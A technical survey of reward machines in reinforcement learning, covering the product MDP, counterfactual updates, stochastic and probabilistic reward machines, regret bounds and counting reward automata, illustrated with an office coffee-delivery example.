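# Extended reward machines: random rewards, counters, symbolic guards and calls to other machines

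## What a reward machine is and what the extensions add

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. A reward machine is a finite automaton (a set of states joined by arrows) that specifies the reward when it depends on what the agent did earlier as well as on its latest step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and other researchers have since added random rewards, counters, stacks, arithmetic conditions and calls from one machine to another. These additions let a designer specify tasks that the plain machine cannot express. They also make it harder to keep the two properties that made the plain machine popular, an efficient learning algorithm and a form that people can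 read.

### A reward that depends on history

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of environment states and A is a finite set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events change neither the probabilities nor the reward.

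Q-learning finds such a policy without knowing p. It keeps a table of estimates q(s, a), each standing for the discounted reward to expect after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. After every step it moves one entry towards a target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) lists the remaining conditions, which are bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink so that their sum diverges but the sum of their squares stays finite. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from a step no matter which policy chose the action.

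The original work on reward machines uses an office task as its example. The agent moves in four directions on a grid. It picks up coffee by entering the coffee cell, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. It earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, and 0 otherwise.

If the environment state is just the agent's position, no function r(s, a, s′) expresses this task, because the same step from the corridor into the office should earn 1 if the agent has been to the coffee cell and 0 if it hasn't. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) writes the reward as a function of the whole trajectory. A programmer could fix the problem by hand by adding a "has coffee" bit to the environment state. A reward machine supplies that bit systematically and gives the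 learning algorithm the rules by which it changes.

### Labels and the machine

A reward machine usually reads events rather than raw positions. A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to a label, which is the set of named events that hold at that step. The office example needs three events (coffee, office, decoration), and most steps have an empty label.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), by the same research group, later gave the definition that many papers now use. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states at which the task ends. The function δᵤ takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state, and δᵣ determines the reward. In the general form, δᵣ gives each machine state its own reward function over (s, a, s′). In the "simple"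 form, it returns one number for each pair of machine state and label. The general form can imitate any simple machine. The office machine is simple and fits in a six-row table, where "guard" means the condition under which the machine takes a transition.

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and not decoration | u₁ | 0 |
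| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office and not decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent passes through the office, finds the coffee, and then returns to the office. The first office visit leaves the machine in u₀ and gives no reward. Finding the coffee moves the machine to u₁, and the next office visit ends the task with a reward of 1.

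All of this depends on the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors never err, which they admit is unrealistic in many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should be in. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still includes a "(perfect)" labelling function in its background definitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues also left open how to learn a machine and its labelling function together, which *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses.

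Krug and Neider also object that someone must write the labelling function for each environment, and then either extend it for every new task or foresee all tasks at the start. They add that without a suitable label a reward machine cannot express even a Markovian reward. This is true of the simple form they consider, but the general form can express any Markovian reward with a single state whose reward function is r itself.

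### The product MDP

Pairing the environment state with the machine state makes the reward Markovian again. The pairs ⟨s, u⟩ are the states of the product MDP. Its transition probability from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine's next state, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise. Its reward is the machine's output in u for that step.

In the office example, the troublesome step into the office cell is now two different steps, earning 0 from ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ and 1 from ⟨corridor, u₁⟩. The reward and the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and action, so the product is an ordinary MDP and the convergence proof for Q-learning applies unchanged. The table gains an index and becomes q(s, u, a). Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so an optimal policy for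 one is optimal for the other.

Pairing each position with a machine state makes the table larger. A grid of 15 by 11 cells has 165 positions, so a machine with two non-terminal states gives 330 pairs, which is still small. A machine with a thousand states would make the table far larger, and several of the extensions have at least that many states once unrolled into ordinary machines.

### One step, many updates

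The agent's designer knows the reward machine, and so can work out what any step would have earned from any other machine state. Plain Q-learning on the product doesn't use this information, but the counterfactual update does. After each real step from s to s′, it goes through every non-terminal machine state ū, looks up the reward and successor that ū would have produced for the observed label, and uses them to update q(s, ū, a).

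For example, suppose every table entry starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The agent has no coffee, so the machine is in u₀. The agent steps from the corridor into the office, and the label is {office}.

- For u₀, the real state, the reward is 0 and the machine stays in u₀. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the entry does not move.
- For u₁, the imagined state, the reward is 1 and the task ends. The target is 1, and q(corridor, u₁, step into office) rises from 0 to 0.5.

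The agent has never held coffee, but the table already records that the office is a good place to take it. If the agent later walks into that corridor cell from the next cell along, still without coffee, the u₁ entry for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent first finds the coffee, the table contains part of the route to the office.

The method is valid because the environment moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) whatever the machine state is. An imagined experience therefore has the same frequency it would have had if the machine had really been in ū, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that the method still converges to an optimal policy. Their 2018 algorithm kept a separate table for each machine state and performed the same updates. The two versions differ only when neural networks replace the tables.

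Updates for imagined machine states are unsound when the machine state and the environment's state are linked. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery grid in which a box vanishes once the agent collects it. Later visits to that cell don't produce the event "box 1 collected", so an update for the imagined state in which box 1 is still uncollected would wrongly record that going to its cell achieves nothing.

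Even where the method is sound, it takes more computation, because each step triggers one update per machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured a running time of 11.9 seconds on a single office task, against 2.5 seconds for plain Q-learning on the product. On a crafting grid with ten tasks learned at once, the method took 49.2 minutes, against 1.3 minutes for Q-learning.

Counterfactual updates help more when the agent happens to reach one subgoal while pursuing another. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to shuttle between two points and received a reward for each lap. The standard algorithm, run on the product of the environment and the reward machine, was no better than random after 30 million steps, while the version with counterfactual updates averaged 9 laps per episode. In a second task, the robot had to pass five markers in a line and received a reward only at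 the last one. There, the imagined states seldom led to new rewards, and counterfactual updates helped only slightly and unreliably.

The learner can also treat each arrow as a subtask with its own small policy and let a higher-level policy choose among arrows, a method that matters for machines that call each other. This method often learns faster at the start, but it can settle on a worse overall policy. In the office, the policy for "get coffee" goes to the nearest coffee cell, even when a slightly farther one lies on the way to the office.

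### Tractability and legibility

Ordinary reward machines have two attractions, the first of which is tractability. The machine is finite and usually small, so the product MDP is only modestly larger than the environment, tabular Q-learning converges on it, and each real step provides learning data for every machine state. Much of this depends on the machine being small. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) notes that methods for learning minimal machines from experience scale poorly as the number of states grows.

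The other is legibility. A person can draw the office machine and answer questions about it by following the rows. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while holding coffee gets nothing, because the decoration guard in u₁ leads to the end with reward 0. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, contrast this with the usual black-box reward function, which returns a number without a reason. *FORM* (2025) also describes reward machines as having "expressive and interpretable specifications". Tools can translate several formal languages into reward machines, so designers need not draw them.

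The labelling function's code determines what the names on the arrows mean, and the diagram does not show that code. A readable specification can also be a bad one. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of a designer who forgets to penalise something. For example, deleting the two decoration rows makes the table easier to read, but the agent then learns to walk through the vases.

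### What an ordinary machine cannot express

Reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages. A formal language is a set of strings; here each letter is a label and each string is a history. The language is regular if a device with a fixed, finite number of states can read any string once, from left to right, and decide whether it belongs. Equivalently, a regular expression can describe the set, using a pattern that combines letters by sequence, choice and repetition. The successful office histories form a regular language because they consist of any number of steps without coffee or decorations, then a coffee step, then any number of steps without the office or decorations, then an office step. Reward machines can also express loops, alternatives, safety constraints and subtasks in any order.

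*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) adds that reward machines cover linear temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "eventually" and "until", when it is interpreted over finite histories. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), they do not fully cover it over infinite histories. A machine without terminal states can give rewards forever, but it cannot express a condition on the infinite sequence as a whole.

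Three tasks show where the limits pinch.

An ordinary reward machine can output only fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a reward that varies by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses the example of a mining task in which an agent sells ore at a market. An ordinary machine can output 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but it cannot represent fluctuating prices. The office task would have the same problem if each delivery earned a tip of varying size. The problem is minor if somebody supplies the machine. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines whose outputs have equal expected values induce the same optimal policy, so a machine that outputs the average price would be enough. The problem is serious when the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it sees, because either no ordinary machine fits the data or the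 fitted one has many extra states that encode noise.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) sets a task in which the agent must observe the letter A some number of times N, then B, then C exactly N times, where N has no upper bound. No ordinary reward machine can express this reward. Suppose one with m states could, and let it read runs of 1, 2, …, m + 1 A's. There are more runs than states, so two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave it in the same state. A B followed by i C's then earns the same reward after either run, but the task should give that reward only after the run of i A's.

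If N had a known maximum, an ordinary machine could count with one state per value. But a machine that can express a task may have too many states to be practical. Levina and colleagues point out that N subtasks that can be done in any order need 2ᴺ machine states, one for each subset completed. With ten boxes, that is 1,024 states, and with twenty it is more than a million.

**A condition on a real-valued quantity.** Suppose the coffee counts only if it is still above 60 degrees on arrival. An ordinary machine can handle this if someone has already defined an event "hot enough" with the threshold built in. It cannot test the temperature itself, and if the threshold is unknown, there are infinitely many candidate events. Nor can it store a running total of a real quantity such as battery charge, which would take infinitely many states. The general form does let the size of a reward depend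 on real numbers, as with the running robot's small penalty for large forces, but labels must still trigger the transitions.

### Where each extension acts

Each extension changes one part of the machine. For example, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory from which the machine can remove only the item it stored last.

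| Part | Ordinary machine | Extended machine | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a fixed number or reward function | a probability distribution over rewards (Corazza and colleagues) | a tip of varying size |
| Transition | one successor for each state and label | a successor drawn at random | one cup in ten spills unnoticed |
| Memory | the machine state alone | counters (Bester and colleagues), a stack (Varricchione and colleagues) or clocks | one cup for each visitor, however many come |
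| Guard | a true-or-false formula over events | a test of whether a number has fallen (Levina and colleagues), arithmetic on the raw state (Krug and Neider), or "all" and "some" over objects (*FORM*) | coffee above 60 degrees; every office served |
| Call | none | one machine starts another and resumes when it finishes (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues) | "fetch coffee" as a part of several errands |

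The counterfactual update needs a reward and a successor for every configuration the machine might have been in, and each extension complicates this differently. When rewards are random, the algorithm has to sample the imagined reward or use its mean. Random transitions make the imagined successor uncertain. With counters or a stack, there may be infinitely many configurations to go through. Arithmetic guards require a smaller change, since Krug and Neider's algorithm still loops over every machine state and only the test on each transition is different. Calls add to the configuration a record of which machines are waiting to resume.

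Several abbreviations in this literature have more than one meaning. "SRM" stands for stochastic reward machine in Corazza and colleagues and for symbolic reward machine in Krug and Neider, who warn that Zhou and Li define "symbolic reward machine" differently. "CRM" in Toro Icarte and colleagues means counterfactual experiences for reward machines, which is a learning method. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for "Counterfactual Reward Machines". Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, use it for a contextual reward machine, which gives each stage of a robot's grasp its own actions and rewards. "HRM" is a hierarchical learning method in Toro Icarte and colleagues and a hierarchy of machines in Furelos-Blanco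 and colleagues.

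## Definitions and guarantees for machines with random rewards or transitions

A reward machine's rewards or its transitions between states can be random. Random rewards add almost no difficulty for the learner, but random transitions can make the best behaviour depend on something the agent cannot observe.

### Random rewards

Corazza and colleagues define a stochastic reward machine by changing the output of a simple reward machine. For machine state u and label ℓ, the output δᵣ(u, ℓ) is a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. The states, the initial state and the deterministic transition function δᵤ are unchanged. The machine has finitely many such distributions, each over a bounded interval. When the machine reads ℓ in state u, it moves to δᵤ(u, ℓ), and the agent receives a reward sampled from δᵣ(u, ℓ). A simple reward machine is the special case in which every interval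 has zero width.

In the mining task, the machine draws the reward for selling each ore from a uniform distribution. An agent that finds the equipment, digs up platinum and walks to the market may earn 0.95 one time and 1 another, although the machine passes through the same states both times.

Given the labels, a stochastic reward machine draws each reward independently of the earlier ones, so it cannot represent some kinds of noise. For example, if the market price stayed high or low for a whole day, the reward from the first sale would predict the reward from the second. The machine cannot represent this dependence because its next state depends only on the labels, not on the rewards it has already output.

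Corazza and colleagues call two machines equivalent in expectation if, on every label sequence, the first rewards have equal means, the second rewards have equal means, and so on to the end. Under this condition, their lemma guarantees that both machines have the same optimal policy. To see why, write m(u, ℓ) for the mean of δᵣ(u, ℓ). The value of a policy π in the product MDP satisfies

q_π(s, u, a) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) [ m(u, ℓ) + γ Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s′, u′) q_π(s′, u′, a′) ]

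where ℓ = L(s, a, s′) and u′ = δᵤ(u, ℓ). Only the mean appears, so replacing every distribution by its mean leaves the value of every policy unchanged. Doing this to both machines turns them into ordinary machines that output the same numbers on every label sequence. They may have different numbers of states, but the agent faces the same reward function either way.

The lemma depends on the agent maximising its expected return. A delivery that always earns 1 has the same expected reward as one whose reward is drawn uniformly between −99 and 101, but a designer who cares about the spread of outcomes would not treat them as the same task.

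Q-learning needs no changes to handle random rewards. Its convergence proof allows them if their distribution depends only on the current state and action, as it does in the product MDP. Suppose a delivery ends the task and earns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the learning rate on the n-th visit is 1/n, the table entry is the average of the rewards so far, which tends to 1. With a fixed learning rate of 0.5, the entry would keep fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.29. This is why the convergence conditions require the learning rate to shrink.

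Corazza and colleagues observe that the counterfactual update also finds the optimal policy when the algorithm samples the rewards of imagined machine states. A designer who knows the machine can use the mean reward instead, which removes the noise and, by the lemma, changes no optimal policy. Apart from inference, the main reason to model the whole distribution is therefore to describe the rewards to a person.

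### Random transitions

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) defines a probabilistic reward machine, whose transitions are random. The machine moves from u to u′ on reading ℓ with probability τ(u′ | u, ℓ), and each move gives a fixed reward ρ(u, ℓ, u′) from a finite set. The reward for reading ℓ in u can still vary, because moves to different successors may give different rewards.

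*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) describes a warehouse robot that must collect an item and deliver it. The item is not ready one time in five and the delivery point is occupied one time in ten, and the robot must wait in either case. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a laundry robot that starts the washing machine with probability 0.95 if it holds an access card and 0.01 if it does not. Both papers also allow random rewards on transitions.

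The product MDP extends directly. Its transition probability from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ under action a is

p(s′ | s, a) × τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′))

and its reward is ρ(u, L(s, a, s′), u′). When every τ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary product. Q-learning on the product converges as before, but the agent can only look up the right table entry if it knows u. With deterministic transitions it can always work u out from the labels. With random transitions the labels are no longer enough.

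The counterfactual update can average over the possible successors of an imagined machine state ū:

target = Σ over u′ of τ(u′ | ū, ℓ) [ ρ(ū, ℓ, u′) + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′) ]

This needs the probabilities τ. A learner that does not know them must either estimate them first or update only the entry for the machine's actual state.

A designer could instead move the randomness into the environment and keep an ordinary machine. Given an environment with m states and a reward-deterministic probabilistic machine (defined below) with n states, Dohmen and colleagues construct an equivalent environment with mn states and an ordinary machine with on the order of 2ⁿ states. They present this as an exponential blow-up that random transitions avoid, but their theorem gives the size of one construction and does not prove that a smaller one is impossible. The construction does not change the labels,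 so the ordinary machine has to track the set of states that the probabilistic machine might be in, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. If the labels of the enlarged environment could also name the probabilistic machine's old and new states, an ordinary machine with a single state would be enough. Random transitions would then be a convenience that lets the designer leave the environment and its labelling function unchanged.

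### A coffee that may be weak

Dohmen and colleagues adapt the office task so that the coffee machine malfunctions one time in ten and produces weak coffee, which earns nothing on delivery. The rows that differ from the ordinary office machine are these:

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee and not decoration | strong cup | 0.9 | 0 |
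| no coffee | coffee and not decoration | weak cup | 0.1 | 0 |
| strong cup | office | end | 1 | 1 |
| weak cup | office | end | 1 | 0 |

If the agent cannot tell a weak cup from a strong one before delivery, it can merge the two middle states into one "has coffee" state, where delivery gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The result is a stochastic reward machine, and by the lemma it has the same optimal policy as an ordinary machine that gives a reward of 0.9 for every delivery. Multiplying the task's only reward by 0.9 does not change which route is best, so the agent should behave as it would if the coffee were always good.

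Now suppose the agent can taste the coffee. In the machine of Dohmen and colleagues this doesn't help, because a second visit to the coffee cell leaves the machine where it is and a weak cup is worth nothing whatever the agent does. But let the agent swap its cup by stepping out of the coffee cell and back in, with the same one-in-ten chance of a weak cup each time. Write G for the value of holding a strong cup at the coffee cell, discounted for the walk to the office, and W for the value of holding a weak one there. With γ = 0.9, the two extra moves cost a factor of 0.81, so

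W = 0.81 × (0.9 G + 0.1 W), which gives W ≈ 0.79 G.

Collecting a cup is therefore worth 0.9 G + 0.1 × 0.79 G ≈ 0.98 G to an agent that can taste the coffee, compared with 0.9 G to one that can't. The optimal policy is now to turn back with a weak cup and go to the office with a strong one. An agent that can't taste the coffee can't follow this policy. Swapping cups doesn't help it either, because the new cup is also strong with probability 0.9 and the swap takes two moves.

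Replacing a random transition with its average is safe only when the agent has no information about the outcome. If the agent has such information and can act on it, the averaged machine defines a different problem with a lower achievable reward.

### Recovering the machine state from rewards

In the warehouse and laundry examples, the robot can see whether the item is on the shelf, so it knows the outcome of each random transition. When an agent can't see the outcome, it may still be able to infer it from the rewards. Dohmen and colleagues call a machine reward-deterministic if, for each machine state and label, no two possible next states give the same reward. An agent that knows such a machine and sees every label and reward can track its state exactly.

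The weak-coffee machine fails this test because both possible outcomes of the coffee step give a reward of 0. If it gave a reward of 0.01 for collecting a strong cup, it would pass, and the agent would know immediately which cup it held.

The inference algorithm of Dohmen and colleagues always produces a reward-deterministic machine. On the weak-coffee task, it found an equivalent machine with a single "has coffee" state, from which delivery gives a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.91. The algorithm moved the randomness from the coffee cell to the office, where the outcome can be seen from the reward.

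Their proofs rely on a further condition that narrows the scope considerably. A machine "encodes" the reward of a task only if the probability of each reward depends solely on the labels so far, so that successive rewards are independent given the labels. The machine with the 0.01 payment breaks this condition, because delivery is certain to succeed after that payment. The definition therefore excludes cases in which an early reward gives useful information about the hidden state.

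Under both conditions, a machine with random transitions can be rewritten as one with deterministic transitions and random rewards. If the machine can reach two states on the same label sequence but with different rewards along the way, both states must give the same distribution over future rewards on every continuation. This is because the machine is reward-deterministic, so the labels and rewards together determine its state, and it encodes the reward, so later rewards do not depend on earlier ones. Merging all such states leaves one successor for each state and label, and a distribution over rewards on each transition. The result is a stochastic reward machine with no more states than the original.

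This also explains why their algorithm can ignore the reward the agent has just received when the agent trains on an inferred machine. The pseudocode draws the next machine state at random from that machine, which does no harm because all the states it can draw have the same future. With the 0.01 reward it would do harm, because one time in ten the algorithm would record a weak cup while the agent held a strong one. With such a machine, a learner should pick the successor state whose reward matches the one it received.

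Some hidden transitions have no finite reduction of this sort. In another variant of the office task, the cup spills unnoticed with probability 0.1 at every step while the agent carries coffee. After k steps the cup is still full with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the average reward for a delivery is 0.9ᵏ. A probabilistic machine with two states and an end state can describe this task, but no finite reward-deterministic machine can. The reward for carrying is always 0, so a reward-deterministic machine would have only one possible next state at each carrying step. With finitely many states, it would eventually repeat one and then give the same average reward for two different values of k.

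Dohmen and colleagues state their convergence theorem for any probabilistic reward machine, but their proof uses a result about models in which observations determine the next state, and that result does not cover the spilling cup example.

An agent that cannot see spills has to keep a belief, a probability for each machine state, and update it with every label and reward. If it can refill the cup, the best moment to do so depends on that belief, so the finite product MDP is no longer enough. This partially observable problem is much harder in general. Bourel and colleagues assume the agent observes the machine state at every step and leave the hidden case to future work. Lin and Zhang's algorithm also reads the machine state at every step.

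### Regret when the learner knows the machine

Convergence proofs guarantee an optimal policy eventually, with no indication of how long it takes. Regret measures the cost of the learning period. Lin and Zhang study training in K episodes of H steps each, T = KH steps in all, and define it as

Regret = Σ over episodes k of [ V*(start of k) − V^πₖ(start of k) ]

Here V* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve in an episode, and V^πₖ is the expected total reward of πₖ, the learner's policy in episode k. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

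Write O for the number of environment states, A for the number of actions and Q for the number of machine states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the machine, including τ, but not the environment's probabilities p. Lin and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, their algorithm's regret is at most

72 ι √(HOAT) + 2500 ι² H²O²A^(3/2) + 4H √(Tι), where ι = ln(6QOAT/ρ).

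The number of machine states appears only inside the logarithm. Up to constants and logarithms, the first term, √(HOAT), dominates once T ≥ H³O³A² and OA ≥ H. The first condition makes √(HOAT) at least as large as H²O²A^(3/2), and the second makes it at least as large as H√T. The bound then matches the known lower bound for ordinary reward machines, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than constants and logarithms.

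The proof works because the only uncertainty lies in the environment. Like many algorithms of its type, Lin and Zhang's acts as if every poorly explored action were somewhat better than the data suggest. Before each episode it estimates p from counts, computes values backwards from the last step of the episode to the first, and adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as the data accumulate. To compute the value of taking a in ⟨s, u⟩, it first averages over the machine's random move:

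W(u, s, a, s′) = Σ over u′ of τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)) V(s′, u′)

This is the same averaging as in the counterfactual update above, and it introduces no error because the learner knows τ. The learner has to estimate only the average of W over the next environment state s′. The bonus therefore depends on how often the agent has taken a in s, regardless of the machine state.

An algorithm that treats the product as an arbitrary MDP must instead estimate separate probabilities for each triple of machine state, environment state and action. Suppose the agent has taken an action in some cell 100 times, spread evenly over 16 machine states. Statistical error is proportional to 1/√n for n samples, so pooling the visits gives an error proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1. Keeping them separate leaves an average of 6.25 visits per machine state, and an error proportional to 1/√6.25 = 0.4.

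The same factor appears in the regret. If T steps are spread evenly over OA pairs of environment state and action, each pair has T/(OA) visits. Summing errors of 1/√n over the visits to one pair gives about 2√(T/(OA)), and summing over all pairs gives about 2√(OAT). A further factor of √H comes from how much the remaining reward in an episode typically varies from step to step, so the regret is of order √(HOAT). The structure-blind method has QOA triples instead of OA pairs, so its regret is of order √(HQOAT). With Q = 16, its regret is 4 times as large, and it needs 16 times as many steps to reach the same average loss per step. With the 1,024 machine states of the ten-box delivery task, its regret is 32 times as large.

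The logarithm has little effect by comparison. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, a billion steps and ρ = 0.05, increasing the number of machine states from one to 16 raises ι from about 30 to about 33.

The factor √Q is the ratio between the guarantees, and not necessarily between the regrets the algorithms achieve. A guarantee that covers every MDP with QO states cannot be better than √(HQOAT), because some MDPs of that size are that hard to learn. Bourel and colleagues point out that the hard MDPs used to prove the corresponding bound for average rewards are not products of an environment and a machine. The lower bound therefore does not prove that an algorithm that ignores this structure must do that badly on a product. In warehouse simulations, Lin and Zhang found that their algorithm had lower regret than one that ignores the structure, and the gap grew with the size of the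 grid.

The bound is also of little use for short training runs. In Lin and Zhang's largest warehouse, with 25 cells, five actions and 15 steps per episode, the condition T ≥ H³O³A² requires about 1.3 billion steps, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't cover computation either. The algorithm sweeps over every pair of environment state and machine state before each episode, so a machine with a million states still requires a lot of computation even if it needs few extra samples.

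Lin and Zhang prove a second result in which the agent explores without using the machine. It first learns, without any reward, policies that reach each environment state as often as possible, and then estimates p from the data those policies collect. With a good enough planner, it can then plan for any history-dependent reward, including one from a machine with counters. This works because an error in p can change a policy's expected return only by a limited amount, which depends on the size of the error, how often the policy encounters it, and the largest possible return G of any trajectory.

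The agent needs on the order of O⁵A³H²G²/ε² episodes to come within ε of optimal, beyond the planner's own error. For the same warehouse with G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 27 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result shows that the agent can explore without the machine, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

### Regret when the learner must estimate the machine's probabilities

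Bourel and colleagues remove the assumption that the agent knows τ. The agent knows which machine states and labels exist and sees the current machine state, but has to estimate the probabilities of both the environment and the machine. Training is one unbroken run without episodes, and the aim is the highest long-run average reward per step, g*. Regret after T steps is T g* minus the total reward received.

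Without episodes, the diameter D of the product MDP replaces the horizon H as the measure of how much reward the agent can lose through a mistake. D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one product state to another, maximized over all ordered pairs of states. If D is large, the agent may need a long time to recover from a bad move.

The algorithm counts environment steps and machine moves separately. It uses these counts to build ranges of plausible probabilities for p and τ, then chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the most favourable plausible model. It follows that policy until the number of visits to some environment state-action pair or machine state-label pair has doubled.

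Searching over all plausible pairs of p and τ is computationally hard in general, because the two unknowns are multiplied together. Bourel and colleagues avoid this by searching a larger set of models, in which the error allowed for their product is the sum of the errors allowed for p and τ. The search then reduces to a linear program, and the larger set still contains the true model with high probability.

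With E for the largest number of relevant labels at any machine state, the regret of one version grows, up to logarithms, as

D √((O²A + Q²E) T)

while a standard structure-blind algorithm has a guarantee of order D Q O √(AT). The number of machine states has returned to the bound, but it is now added to the environment's contribution instead of multiplying it. Take O = 25, A = 5, Q = 16 and E = 4. The square root of O²A + Q²E is about 64, against 894 for QO√A, so the guarantee improves by a factor of about 14. Dropping the machine's term Q²E would reduce 64 only to 56. In this example, then, estimating the machine adds about 15% to the bound.

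A second version of the algorithm uses tighter ranges, and the leading terms of its bound depend on how many successors are possible. For a machine like the weak-coffee one, where a label leads to at most two states, the machine's contribution under the square root is at most 2QE, which is 128 in the example above instead of 1,024. The bound also gains an extra term proportional to D Q²O²AE, about 3.2 million times D here. This term grows only slightly faster than log T, so its share of the bound shrinks as training goes on, but for a long time it is much larger than the rest of the bound.

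The bound can depend further on Q through the diameter D. Bourel and colleagues give an example with two environment states and Q machine states arranged in a ring, where each relevant label moves the machine one place round. If the environment changes state with probability 0.1 at each step, the diameter is about 81 for 16 machine states and about 801 for 160. Because the machine can only move to a neighbouring state at each step, they define a "restricted" diameter for ordinary machines, which counts only the travel between machine states that are reachable in one step. In the ring it is at most about 21 for any Q. Restricted diameters then replace D in the part of the bound that grows with O and A. Bourel and colleagues have not managed to extend this to random transitions.

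Bourel and colleagues also prove that, for suitable sizes, there are environments with ordinary machines in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times √(DOAT), even if it knows the machine and its rewards. This lower bound does not contain Q, and it is well below the upper bounds, which contain D instead of √D. They think it is probably too low for machines with random transitions, since the machines in their proof have none. In December 2024 the only other regret analysis they knew of for probabilistic machines was Lin and Zhang's, which assumes that the learner already knows the machine. They leave open how much regret a learner must incur to discover a machine's random transitions.

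## Definitions and size bounds for machines with counters, stacks or clocks

A machine with random rewards or transitions has only the states its designer specified. Counters, stacks and clocks add memory beyond the states, so the number of configurations can grow while the number of states stays small. The learner needs a value for each configuration, and the size of the resulting table determines how well the ordinary algorithms work on these machines.

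### Counting reward automata

Bester and colleagues define a counting reward automaton as a tuple ⟨U, F, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, u₀⟩ with k counters, each holding a non-negative integer. U is a finite set of non-terminal states, F is the set of terminal states, u₀ is the initial state, Σ is the set of possible labels, and Δ is the set of reward functions the automaton can output. The transition function δ and the output function λ both take the machine state, the label and one zero-test bit per counter as input. The bit is 0 if the counter is at zero and 1 otherwise. δ gives the next state and an integer to add to each counter, and λ gives the reward function for the step. A simpler variant outputs a number instead of a reward function. The automaton can also make a silent move, which changes its configuration without reading a label.

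The task "see A N times, then B, then C N times" needs two non-terminal states and one counter:

| Machine state | Label | Counter | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (counting A's) | A | any | u₀ | +1 | 0 |
| u₀ | B | above zero | u₁ | none | 0 |
| u₁ (counting C's) | C | above zero | u₁ | −1 | 0 |
| u₁ | none (silent move) | zero | end | none | 1 |

Steps with an empty label change nothing. In Donnelly and colleagues' version of the environment, a letter out of order ends the task in failure.

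Take N = 2. The automaton starts in ⟨u₀, 0⟩, and two A's take it to ⟨u₀, 1⟩ and then ⟨u₀, 2⟩. The B moves it to ⟨u₁, 2⟩. The first C lowers the counter to 1 and the second lowers it to 0. The silent move then ends the task with a reward of 1. An agent that stops after one C leaves the automaton in ⟨u₁, 1⟩ and earns nothing. The same four rows also work for N = 2,000.

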